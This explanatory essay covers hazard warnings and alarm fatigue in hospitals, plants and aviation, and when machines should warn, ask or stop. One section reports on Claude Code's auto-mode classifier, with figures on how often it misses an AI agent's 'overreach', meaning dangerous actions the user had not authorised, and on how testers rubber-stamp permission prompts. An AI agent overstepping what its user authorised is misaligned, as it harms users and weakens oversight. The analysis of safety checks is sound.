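Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which means acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions when none does.

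Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* explains that, in theory, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are true, and reliance only on the negative predictive value, the share of silences in which there is no hazard. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, only about 1 percent of warnings from the truck in the constructed example are true, but it misses a hazard in only one of about 990,000 silent situations. A rational operator would therefore doubt each warning and hardly watch the truck when it is silent.

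In practice, people's compliance with alarms and their reliance on them are not independent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 80 trials the gauge left its safe range, and the students had to press a key. Eight students had no aid, and eight had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right 60 percent of the time. One alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

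| Alarm | Response time, all failures | Response time after a true alarm | Sensitivity to failures (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | n/a | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Misses only | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| False alarms only | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Misses did not affect compliance. When the alarm that missed most failures did sound, students responded as fast as those with the perfect alarm. False alarms damaged both responses. Students whose system gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also did worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though their alarm never missed a failure.

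One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that people notice false alarms more than misses and so come to distrust the whole system. Students who glanced at the gauge early may instead have been preparing for an alarm that was almost certain to come, because the system prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues considered this too, but if the students were preparing, it is odd that they then took longer to decide.

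Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry under different conditions. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, they saw either a red cue, meaning the digit was there, or a green cue, meaning it wasn't. Students relied on the green cues when 95 percent of the red cues were right, but not when only 75 percent were, although 90 percent of the green cues were right in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green cues made no measurable difference to how students responded to the red ones. Because every image had a cue and the students always learned whether they had been right, false alarms shouldn't have been easier to notice than misses.

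False alarms are not always this harmful. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe gave 12 student pilots an alerting system that produced as many false alarms as misses, and another 12 a system that produced four times as many false alarms as misses. The second group was better at recognising conflicts with other aircraft and at the flying task. About 70 percent of its alerts were true, compared with 56 percent for the false-alarm group in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to rare hazards, where most alerts are false, as most of the truck's are.

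### False alarms that make sense

Operators can respond very differently to two alarm systems that have the same positive predictive value. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, classify alarms by whether the designer intended them, whether the driver can tell what caused them, and whether they are useful. A false alarm in their sense, such as one set off by sensor noise, meets none of these criteria. An unnecessary alarm fails only the last, because the driver can see the car that set it off and understands why the system reacted, but doesn't need the help.

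They tested the difference with 64 drivers in a simulator. During a 27-minute drive, each driver met 12 harmless events, such as a vehicle drifting briefly into the lane, and 5 dangerous ones. One group had no warning system, and another heard alarms only for the 5 dangers. The remaining two groups heard those 5 alarms and 12 extra ones. In one group, the extra alarms accompanied the harmless events. In the other, they came 100 m before or after those events, so they seemed random.

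Drivers braked for 82 percent of the unnecessary alarms but only 35 percent of the false ones. Some of that difference comes from the events themselves, since a driver may brake for a drifting vehicle without any alarm. But drivers who heard the unnecessary alarms also braked more often than drivers who encountered the same events without an alarm. The group that heard them rated their trust in the system at 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.3 for the group with only accurate alarms and 2.5 for the group with random alarms.

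These habits carried over to the four dangerous events that developed gradually, where drivers accustomed to unnecessary alarms braked most often, and those accustomed to random ones braked less and swerved more. In the fifth event, a parked car pulled out suddenly, and the type of system made no measurable difference. Collisions were rare in every group, so the experiment shows a change in how people drove but not a reduction in crashes.

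A designer can sometimes turn a false alarm into an unnecessary one by showing its cause. If the yard truck misidentifies a shadow as a person, a camera picture with the shadow outlined lets the operator see the mistake in a second. However, drivers slowed by an average of 3.35 m/s for unnecessary alarms, and a truck operator who did the same would delay many deliveries.

Even random alarms had some value for drivers who weren't watching the road. Half of the drivers had to search through lists on a touchscreen while driving. When a danger developed gradually, these distracted drivers took their foot off the accelerator sooner with any of the three warning systems, including the one that gave random alarms, than with none. A remote operator busy with another truck is similarly distracted.

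A false first warning can also slow an operator's response to the next one. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, gave 80 drivers in a simulator three alerts, one of them false, that an emergency vehicle was coming up behind them. Drivers whose first alert was true held the emergency vehicle up by 1.6 seconds on average, while those whose first alert was false held it up by 8.5 seconds when the next one was true. By the third alert, the two groups were about equal. In the yard, an operator's first alarm would almost certainly be false, so the company could stage a few real hazards with a dummy during training.

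### Alarm fatigue

In 2010 a patient died in a prestigious American hospital after a monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that the nurses had become less attentive to alarms because there were so many, and that this alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm at 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. Most of the 2.56 million alarms were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible. That came to 187 per bed per day, or one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8 percent of them false. Many of the true ones required no action either. Of 168 true alarms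 for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to treat.

*An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that the share of alarms that were true ranged across six heart rhythms from 3.3 percent for a very slow rhythm to 68.7 percent for ventricular fibrillation, which is often fatal. A nurse who judges every alarm by the average will therefore be too sceptical of alarms for ventricular fibrillation.

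The hospital's own settings caused some of the noise. The manufacturer had set the alarms for five heart rhythms to appear only as silent text, but the hospital had made them audible. One was for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that some patients have all the time. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding this alarm only when the condition starts or stops. They also found that monitors gave false alarms when the heart signal was weak at some electrodes but clear at others. Monitors could avoid these false alarms by checking all the electrodes. The study counted alarms but did not time nurses' responses, so it measures the burden on staff but not the effect on care.

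A short delay before sounding can remove many alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87 percent lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have spared the nurses most of those alarms, but it would also have delayed the alarms for babies who really were in trouble.

### Limits on the number of alarms

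Oil, gas and chemical plants, which have had disasters involving ignored alarms, limit the number of alarms per operator. HPOG, which publishes guidance on human performance in the oil and gas industry, describes explosions that killed two people at an Australian gas plant in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and had reached 8,500 during one incident.

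The best-known limit on alarm rates comes from EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. According to the guide, as cited by ABB, a maker of control systems, an operator can realistically handle about one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. ISA-18.2, an American standard, also covers alarm management. The table shows typical targets from Emerson, another maker, and the levels at which a plant should act.

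| Measure | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per operator in 10 minutes, on average | 1 to 2 | More than 3 |
| Alarms per operator per day | Fewer than 288 | More than 432 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | More than 15% |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

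Companies often copy such targets from EEMUA 191. The guide followed a major explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven in 1994 and a 1998 research report on alarm management for HSE, the British safety regulator. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* lists further reading on all three. But the limit on what an operator can "realistically" deal with is a judgement about workload, and it doesn't identify a rate at which responses begin to fail. Reising and Montgomery (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles and found that about a third met the limit. This shows that plants can meet it, but not that operators respond well when plants do.

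A limit on the alarm rate also doesn't account for whether the alarms are true. In the constructed example, the operator with ten trucks gets 50 false alarms in an eight-hour shift, or about one every ten minutes. The company would meet the targets in the table even though 99 percent of its warnings were false. Slaugenhaupt argues in *From managing to optimizing alarms* that good alarms depend on making the right choices, not on reaching a particular number, and the truck figures support this.

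### What a warning can contain

Apart from getting the operator's attention, a warning can carry six kinds of information.

| Content | Example from the truck | What it helps the operator do |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | "Person ahead" | Know what to look for |
| Predicted consequence | "Collision at 8 m/s" | Judge how serious it is |
| Time left | "5 seconds to stop it" | Decide whether there is time to check |
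| Confidence | "About half of these warnings are true" | Decide how carefully to check |
| Evidence | Camera picture with the person outlined | Judge whether the warning is right |
| Proposed remedy | "Stop" | Act without working out a solution |

The countdown in a warning should show how long the operator has to respond, not the time until the collision. If the truck detects an obstacle at 60 m, a countdown to the collision would start at 6.7 seconds, but the operator has only 5.2 seconds to press the button.

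An alarm that identifies the hazard doesn't always speed up the response. *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance* (Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues, 2007) tested 40 drivers with four kinds of danger. Half heard the same alarm for every danger, and half heard a different sound for each, such as a rumble on the left when the car drifted left. Both groups took 1.08 seconds on average to respond. But a driver can find most dangers by looking through the windscreen, whereas an operator with ten trucks might have to search ten camera views if the alarm didn't identify the truck.

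The same experiment shows that false alarms can also cause needless action. Drivers reacted wrongly to fewer than 2 percent of the false alarms when a quarter of all alarms were false, but to 39 percent when three-quarters were.

### Showing confidence and giving reasons

A likelihood display shows how confident the system is, often with a milder signal for uncertain cases. Wickens and Colcombe tested a three-level version, which did no better overall than a two-level alert. A clear conflict with another aircraft produced a red border or the spoken words "conflict, conflict". A borderline case, in which the other aircraft would pass 3 or 4 miles away, produced an amber border or "traffic, traffic". Only the 3-mile passes counted as conflicts, so about half of the milder alerts were true.

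The extra level sometimes made pilots perform worse. In the first experiment, pilots responded faster with it when the flying task was easy but more slowly when it was hard. They also flew less accurately, mainly when the alerts were visual. An amber alert leaves the pilot to judge the hardest cases, which may be why it was a burden when the pilot was busy. However, in an earlier experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, a likelihood alarm helped people respond to the hazard when their other task was difficult. The evidence is too mixed to show when the extra level is worth having.

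Giving reasons and evidence with a warning could help an operator reject a false warning and act on a true one, but people do not always make that distinction. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), a study of how people respond to an automated adviser, participants followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time and wrong advice 68 percent of the time. Their stated trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance. A company that surveys its operators about trust will therefore learn little about whether they will act on an alarm.

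A written reason can make a wrong warning more convincing without making it easier to check, and language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any forecast. In the Python example, "some services may stop working" gives the operator nothing specific to check. If the message listed the services that use the old version, the operator could look them up. Similarly, the camera picture lets the operator check the warning about the truck.

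### Sound, sight and touch

People can listen while they look at something else, so an audible warning suits an operator whose eyes are busy. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, pilots were much better at recognising conflicts with spoken alerts than with visual ones (a *d′* of 2.14 against 1.37), and they flew equally well with both. In the second experiment, where false alarms were more common, the advantage shrank and there were signs that the spoken alerts disrupted the flying. In the emergency-vehicle study, drivers who heard the alert delayed the vehicle by 3.4 seconds, against 5.4 seconds for those who saw the same words on the dashboard.

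Making a warning audible doesn't help if people have learned to ignore it. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants who watched road scenes ignored sound cues once these included false alarms, whether or not the cues were fairly reliable. People can also fail to hear a warning, and 15 percent of the drivers in Weibull and colleagues' study had impaired hearing.

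Warning by touch avoids some of these problems. Weibull and colleagues cite earlier work in which vibration made a warning feel more urgent without making it more annoying. Like the take-over studies in which sound or vibration sped up responses, most of this research concerns drivers, who are in contact with a seat and a steering wheel. A remote operator could wear a vibrating wristband, but a simple buzz wouldn't identify which of ten trucks was in trouble, so she would still need a message on the screen.

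### Ranking warnings from several machines

An operator with ten trucks may get several warnings at once. In a made-up example, three arrive together, she needs 5 seconds to deal with each, and her response always prevents the harm. The trucks are stopped or moving slowly, so she has more time than in the earlier example. Injuring a person counts as 1,000 units of harm and scraping a trailer as 20.

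| Truck | Predicted harm | Risk | Expected cost | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pulls away with a worker in the trailer | 30% | 300 | 12 s |
| 5 | Hits someone at a crossing | 5% | 50 | 7 s |
| 7 | Scrapes a parked trailer | 90% | 18 | 6 s |

If the console sorts the warnings by risk, the operator deals with truck 7 and then truck 3, but reaches truck 5 too late, at an expected cost of 50. If it sorts them by expected cost, she starts with truck 3 and is too late for the other two, at a cost of 68. If it sorts them by time left, she saves the parked trailer but is too late for both people, at a cost of 350. The best order is truck 5 and then truck 3, which sacrifices the trailer at a cost of 18. To find this order, the console has to combine the size of the harm, its probability and the time left.

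Real warnings arrive at different times and with uncertain probabilities, and an order that keeps changing would confuse the operator. A simpler method is to give each type of warning a fixed priority. Emerson's targets are for about 80 percent of alarms to have low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. If a yard gave half its warnings high priority, the label would no longer help operators decide which to handle first.

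The console can also combine warnings that have the same cause. If fog blinds the cameras on all ten trucks, ten separate alarms within a minute would almost meet IChemE's definition of an alarm flood. A single message that the fog has affected every truck would give the operator the same information and let her slow them all with one command.

### A bad and a good wording

Suppose truck 7 detects a person 60 m ahead, near dock 4. A poor warning might read:

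> CAUTION: OBJECT DETECTION EVENT ON UNIT 07. COLLISION PROBABILITY 0.31. OPERATOR ATTENTION REQUIRED.

A better one would be:

> Truck 7: person ahead, dock 4. Stop now.

With the better message, the console plays a sound and opens the truck's front camera view with the person outlined. A bar next to the stop button shrinks to nothing in 5 seconds.

| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Person" replaces "object" | Show how serious the harm would be without spelling it out |
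| The message adds the dock number | Help the operator find the place on the camera |
| "Stop now" replaces "attention required" | Give her an action she can take immediately |
| A picture replaces the probability | Let her check the warning, and understand it if it is false |
| The bar shows the time to respond | Keep her from checking for too long |
| Ordinary letters replace capitals | Make the text easier to read |
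| A sound accompanies the text | Reach her when she is looking at another truck |

She reads about four words a second, so she needs more than 3 of her 5 seconds for the first message and 2 for the second. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004) advises keeping warnings as brief as possible and avoiding text in capitals, which is hard to read. Leaving out the probability loses some information, but she would have to stop the truck whether the probability of a person was 31 percent or 90 percent.

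Occupational Health & Safety adds that an experienced person may need only a reminder, while a novice may need more detail. A warning can also include more detail when the operator has more time to read it. The map's caution, shown 15 seconds before the blind corner, could read: "Truck 7: blind corner in 120 m. Two people were working there five minutes ago. Slow down?" Other trucks' cameras could supply the second sentence. That sentence would change from trip to trip, which would give the operator some reason to keep reading a caution that appears 40 times a shift.

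## Choosing between warning, asking and stopping

The designer has to decide what the machine does while the operator reads a warning. It can carry on, pause or stop, and the choice matters most when nobody responds.

### Four responses to a predicted hazard

| Response | What the machine does | What happens if the operator doesn't react |
|---|---|---|
| Inform and continue | Reports the hazard and carries on | The action goes ahead |
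| Ask and wait | Holds the action until someone approves or refuses it | Nothing happens, and the work stands still |
| Stop unless overruled | Announces a stop, and stops when a set time runs out | The machine stops |
| Stop at once | Stops first and reports afterwards | The machine has already stopped |

A machine can ask its operator and wait for an answer only if it can safely pause. A coding agent can leave a command unexecuted all night, but the yard truck in the constructed example keeps driving at 8 m/s while it waits.

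Stopping unless overruled works better for the truck, and it leaves the operator almost as much time to decide. If a person is standing 60 m ahead, the truck can wait until it is 12 m away before braking. This gives the operator 5 seconds to decide, compared with 5.2 seconds if the truck relied on her alone. If she sees on the camera that the "person" is a shadow, she cancels the stop. If she is slow, the truck brakes by itself. She might still cancel a stop that was needed, so the console could block cancellation until she has opened the camera view.

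### A rule for choosing

A designer can choose a response by working through four questions:

1. Is there time for a slow operator to respond? If not, asking is useless, so go straight to question 4.
2. Can someone cheaply undo the result? If so, inform the operator and continue.
3. Does the right decision depend on something only the operator knows, such as what she wanted done? If so, ask and wait, or stop unless overruled if the machine can't safely hold still.
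4. Is the forecast confident enough to justify the risk of a needless stop? If so, stop at once. Otherwise inform and continue.

The last question has a numerical answer. Let *p* be the predicted risk, *H* the cost of the harm and *S* the cost of stopping a harmless action. Continuing costs *pH* on average and stopping costs (1 − *p*)*S*, so the machine should stop when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *H*).

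If the harm is 1,000 units and a needless stop costs 20, the machine should stop at any risk above about 2 percent.

Asking is worthwhile only if the operator's answers are good enough. Let *A* be the cost of interrupting her, *m* the chance that she approves a harmful action and *n* the chance that she refuses a harmless one. Asking then costs

*A* + *pmH* + (1 − *p*)*nS*.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. The deletion has a 5 percent risk of serious harm, and an interruption counts as a loss of 1. The other losses are as before, and all these figures are invented.

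| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Continue | 50 |
| Stop | 19 |
| Ask an operator who is wrong 10 percent of the time either way | 7.9 |
| Ask an operator who approves 86 percent of harmful actions and refuses 3 percent of harmless ones | 44.6 |

Asking is the best choice with the careful operator but much worse than stopping with the careless one. If an operator refuses 3 percent of harmless actions, asking her is better than stopping only if she catches more than about 65 percent of the harmful ones. If the company could restore the folder from a backup at a cost of 5, continuing would cost only 0.25, and it wouldn't be worth interrupting even the careful operator.

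### Removing the hazard comes first

All four responses deal with a hazard that already exists. Safety engineers try to remove the hazard before they consider warnings. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, ranks the options by preference, and the constructed yard could use all of them.

| Order | Measure | In the yard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the hazard | Route the trucks so that they never cross a footpath |
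| 2 | Change the design to reduce the risk | Lower the speed to 6 m/s, which cuts the stopping distance from 10.7 m to 6 m |
| 3 | Add safety devices | Connect the dock lock to the brakes, so the truck can't pull away while someone is loading |
| 4 | Add warning devices | Alert the operator |
| 5 | Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Teach the dock workers to stay out of the truck's lane |

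A footpath that doesn't cross the truck's route protects people even when the operator is asleep, while a warning works only if she notices it, believes it and acts in time. Similarly, a predictive guardrail that blocks a software agent's command is a safety device, while a prompt asking the user to approve it is closer to a warning. Companies may be tempted to start at the fourth row because adding a message costs less than moving a footpath.

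### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an airliner coming in to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the layout of the airspace created the hazard. A published helicopter route passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the river's east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a landing airliner, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

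Several warnings could have compensated for this, but none led either aircraft to turn away in time. The first in the table comes from a simulation.

| Seconds before the collision | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | An app on the helicopter pilots' tablets could have shown the airliner and sounded an alert | The pilots probably weren't looking at the tablets, and their helmets couldn't receive the sound |
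| About 26 | A conflict alert activated in the control tower | About 6 seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner |
| About 20 | A voice in the airliner's cockpit announced "Traffic, traffic" | The pilots' training told them not to manoeuvre on this alert alone |
| 17 | The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner | Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key, which blocked the words "pass behind that" |

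The controller was handling helicopters and airliners together. According to *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), he was responsible for 12 aircraft about 90 seconds before the collision, and he and the pilots made 29 transmissions in the last two minutes. The tower's alert also looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81 to 87 percent of such alerts are a nuisance, and recommends that the alert show how severe the conflict is.

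The controller's question prompted the helicopter's instructor to tell the pilot to come left about 6 seconds before the collision. The instructor added that he thought this was why the controller was asking. He had to guess what the controller wanted because the controller's instruction had been blocked.

The NTSB listed the placement of the helicopter route first in its probable cause, along with the FAA's failure to review such routes and act on earlier recommendations. It also cited the air traffic system's dependence on pilots keeping clear of aircraft they could see, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so effectively. Evidence of the danger had been available for years. From October 2021 to December 2024, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Eliminating the hazard, the first measure in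 the engineers' order, came after the accident, when the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts in March 2025.

### From advice to instruction

The airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, has two levels of alert. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that a traffic advisory alerts the pilots to a possible threat, and a resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend to avoid it. Pilots must obey a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else.

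The airliner's crew never received an instruction because the collision happened below 900 feet, where TCAS II can give a descending aircraft only advice. The designers chose this limit to reduce nuisance alerts during normal operations.

The NTSB simulated the same encounter with a newer system, ACAS Xa, and with the limit lowered to 300 feet. The risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 percent. With the usual limit, the newer system gave its traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier but still gave no instruction.

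The 90 percent figure depends on pilots following the system's advisories. The NTSB thought this crew would probably have complied, because their airline trained them to. But pilots overall comply far less reliably than the rule demands. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, analysed a year of radar data on resolution advisories over the core of the continent. FlightGlobal reports that after 8 seconds, pilots were correctly following only 38 percent of the first advisories, had not followed nearly 24 percent, and had done the opposite in 33 percent of cases.

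Eurocontrol said that its study was not well suited to showing directly whether these responses made flying less safe. Some pilots may have had the other aircraft in sight, although they are required to follow the instruction even then. Still, an instruction that a person has to carry out has much of the weakness of a warning. To help crews follow the instructions, Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that guides the pilot's steering.

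### Taking over from the pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". His instructor told him three times over the radio to recover, the last time in terror. The student did not respond. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

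Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, it first prompts the pilot, takes control if the pilot does nothing, and hands control back once the aircraft is on a safe path. Its requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground deliberately, and a system that kept pulling them away would stop them doing their job.

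The designers therefore made the system wait until after a human pilot would have manoeuvred, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains. By then an alert pilot has had a chance to pull up, so the system seldom takes the decision away from the pilot. Recovering this late requires a hard manoeuvre. According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), engineers in this field agree that an intervention is free of nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive".

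Shapiro reports that the Air Force's tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from the company that makes the F-16, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Cases like the Arizona one are convincing because no better warning could have helped an unconscious pilot. The count of rescues doesn't show how often the system has intervened needlessly in service, which would matter to anyone copying it.

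Auto GCAS also has an unusually easy forecasting problem because the ground doesn't move, the map shows where it is, and no pilot wants to hit it. A truck that has to predict what a worker will do next is more likely to be wrong, so it can't wait until the last moment as safely.

### Warning drivers or braking for them

Cars provide evidence of how much automatic action adds to a warning, because manufacturers have sold the same models with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared crash rates using police-reported crashes from 22 states. For the warning alone and the warning with braking, she compared cars that had the optional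 system with the same models without it. Low-speed braking was standard on two Volvo models, so she compared those with other midsize luxury vehicles.

| System | Fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Fewer such crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 27% | 20% |
| Automatic braking at low speed | 43% | 45% |
| Warning with automatic braking | 50% | 56% |

The warning alone prevented roughly half as many crashes as the warning with braking. People who pay extra for a safety system may also drive more carefully, which could inflate both figures but wouldn't easily explain the gap between them. Different manufacturers made the systems, so better sensors may explain part of the gap. The Volvo buyers didn't choose low-speed braking as an extra, but they may differ from people who buy other makes.

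Automatic braking can also wait a second or two longer than a warning because it doesn't have to leave time for the driver to react, and some apparent hazards go away in that time.

### When software keeps asking for permission

The coding agent Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. In August 2026 its maker, Anthropic, made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode a second program, called a classifier, checks the commands and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the change and unusually detailed figures on how people answer approval prompts. Anthropic sells the product, ran or paid for the tests, and published the figures to support the change.

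Users approved 97 percent of the permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected 39 percent of the plans, so they were evidently willing to say no. But users can reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, so these rejections don't show that anyone found a danger.

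An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
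|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, and the automatic check caught 937, or 89 percent. Together they would have caught 943, so the testers would have added less than one percentage point. The testers also got worse as prompts accumulated, much as nurses do with alarms. They refused about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same.

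These testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs and would lose nothing if a command destroyed it. A programmer may well check more carefully when a command would delete her own work. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, which probably made them easier for a classifier to catch than commands whose danger depends on what the user wanted. The experiment measured only how many planted commands each side caught, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

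Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence, because the modes weren't randomly assigned, so users may have chosen them to suit the task, and because a language model graded the harm.

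The false-alarm figures come from an earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage is quick and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at length about whatever the first flags, and an action stays blocked only if both stages flag it.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions from real use) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
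| Real cases of overreach missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it let through about two and a half times as many cases of overreach, in which the agent tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, the second stage would spare users about 7,800 needless blocks for each extra dangerous action it let through, which many of them would probably accept. With only 52 cases, however, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

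### What only the operator knows

Those misses are also the best argument for leaving some decisions to people. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may or may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. The agent can't settle this by forecasting consequences, because only the user knows what she meant.

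People can also have good reasons to override a stop. If a shed next to the yard truck catches fire, the operator may want to drive the truck through a fence to save the cargo, but software that blocks every collision would prevent this. An automatic check also has the same blind spots on every machine that runs it, whereas an operator may notice the steel pipes that the truck's sensors can't detect.

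The argument for automatic stopping is that people can use their knowledge only if they are paying attention. A user who approves the sixtieth prompt without reading it adds nothing to the decision, however much she knows about the project. The pilot in Arizona was in no state to keep his plane from hitting the ground. A mistaken stop may also do little harm. If the classifier blocks a harmless command, for example, the agent can usually find another way with little extra work.

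For software agents, the evidence favours having the machine block actions that would be harmful whatever the user wanted, and ask the user only the few questions that depend on her intentions. Claude Code already works partly like this. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Asking the user about a whole plan might also help, because a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve. However, nobody planted dangers in the plans studied, so we don't know how many dangers users would catch.

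### When stopping is dangerous

If no operator answers in time, the system needs a safe fallback it can carry out by itself. For the yard truck this is usually braking, but stopping isn't always safer. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so Auto GCAS makes it climb. If a railway siding crosses the hypothetical yard, a truck that brakes whenever it loses its video link could stop on the tracks. A software agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases may leave half of them in each.

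A fallback can also do harm when the software misjudges what has happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for an impact on the taxi's side and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over makes sense after many minor collisions, but this taxi had already stopped and had time to ask a person and wait. Someone looking through its cameras might have realised where she was.

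Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that break no safety rule from the smaller set of states from which a backup can keep the machine safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, so it breaks no rule, but no brake can stop it in time. The backup must take over before the machine leaves the smaller set. They add that the safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the underlying model, so a truck whose model is based on dry ground can leave the smaller set on a patch of oil without detecting it.

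The truck at the siding should therefore check that the road beyond the tracks is clear before it drives onto them. The agent with the customer records should make a backup before it moves the first one, so that it can undo a half-finished job. In both cases the best time to ask the operator is before the action starts, while it is still safe to wait.

Even a sound fallback can cause trouble if many machines use it at once. If fog blinds ten trucks and they all stop where they are, one may block a gate that an ambulance needs. A company could avoid this by marking places in the yard where trucks may not stop.

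### Who answers for an ignored warning

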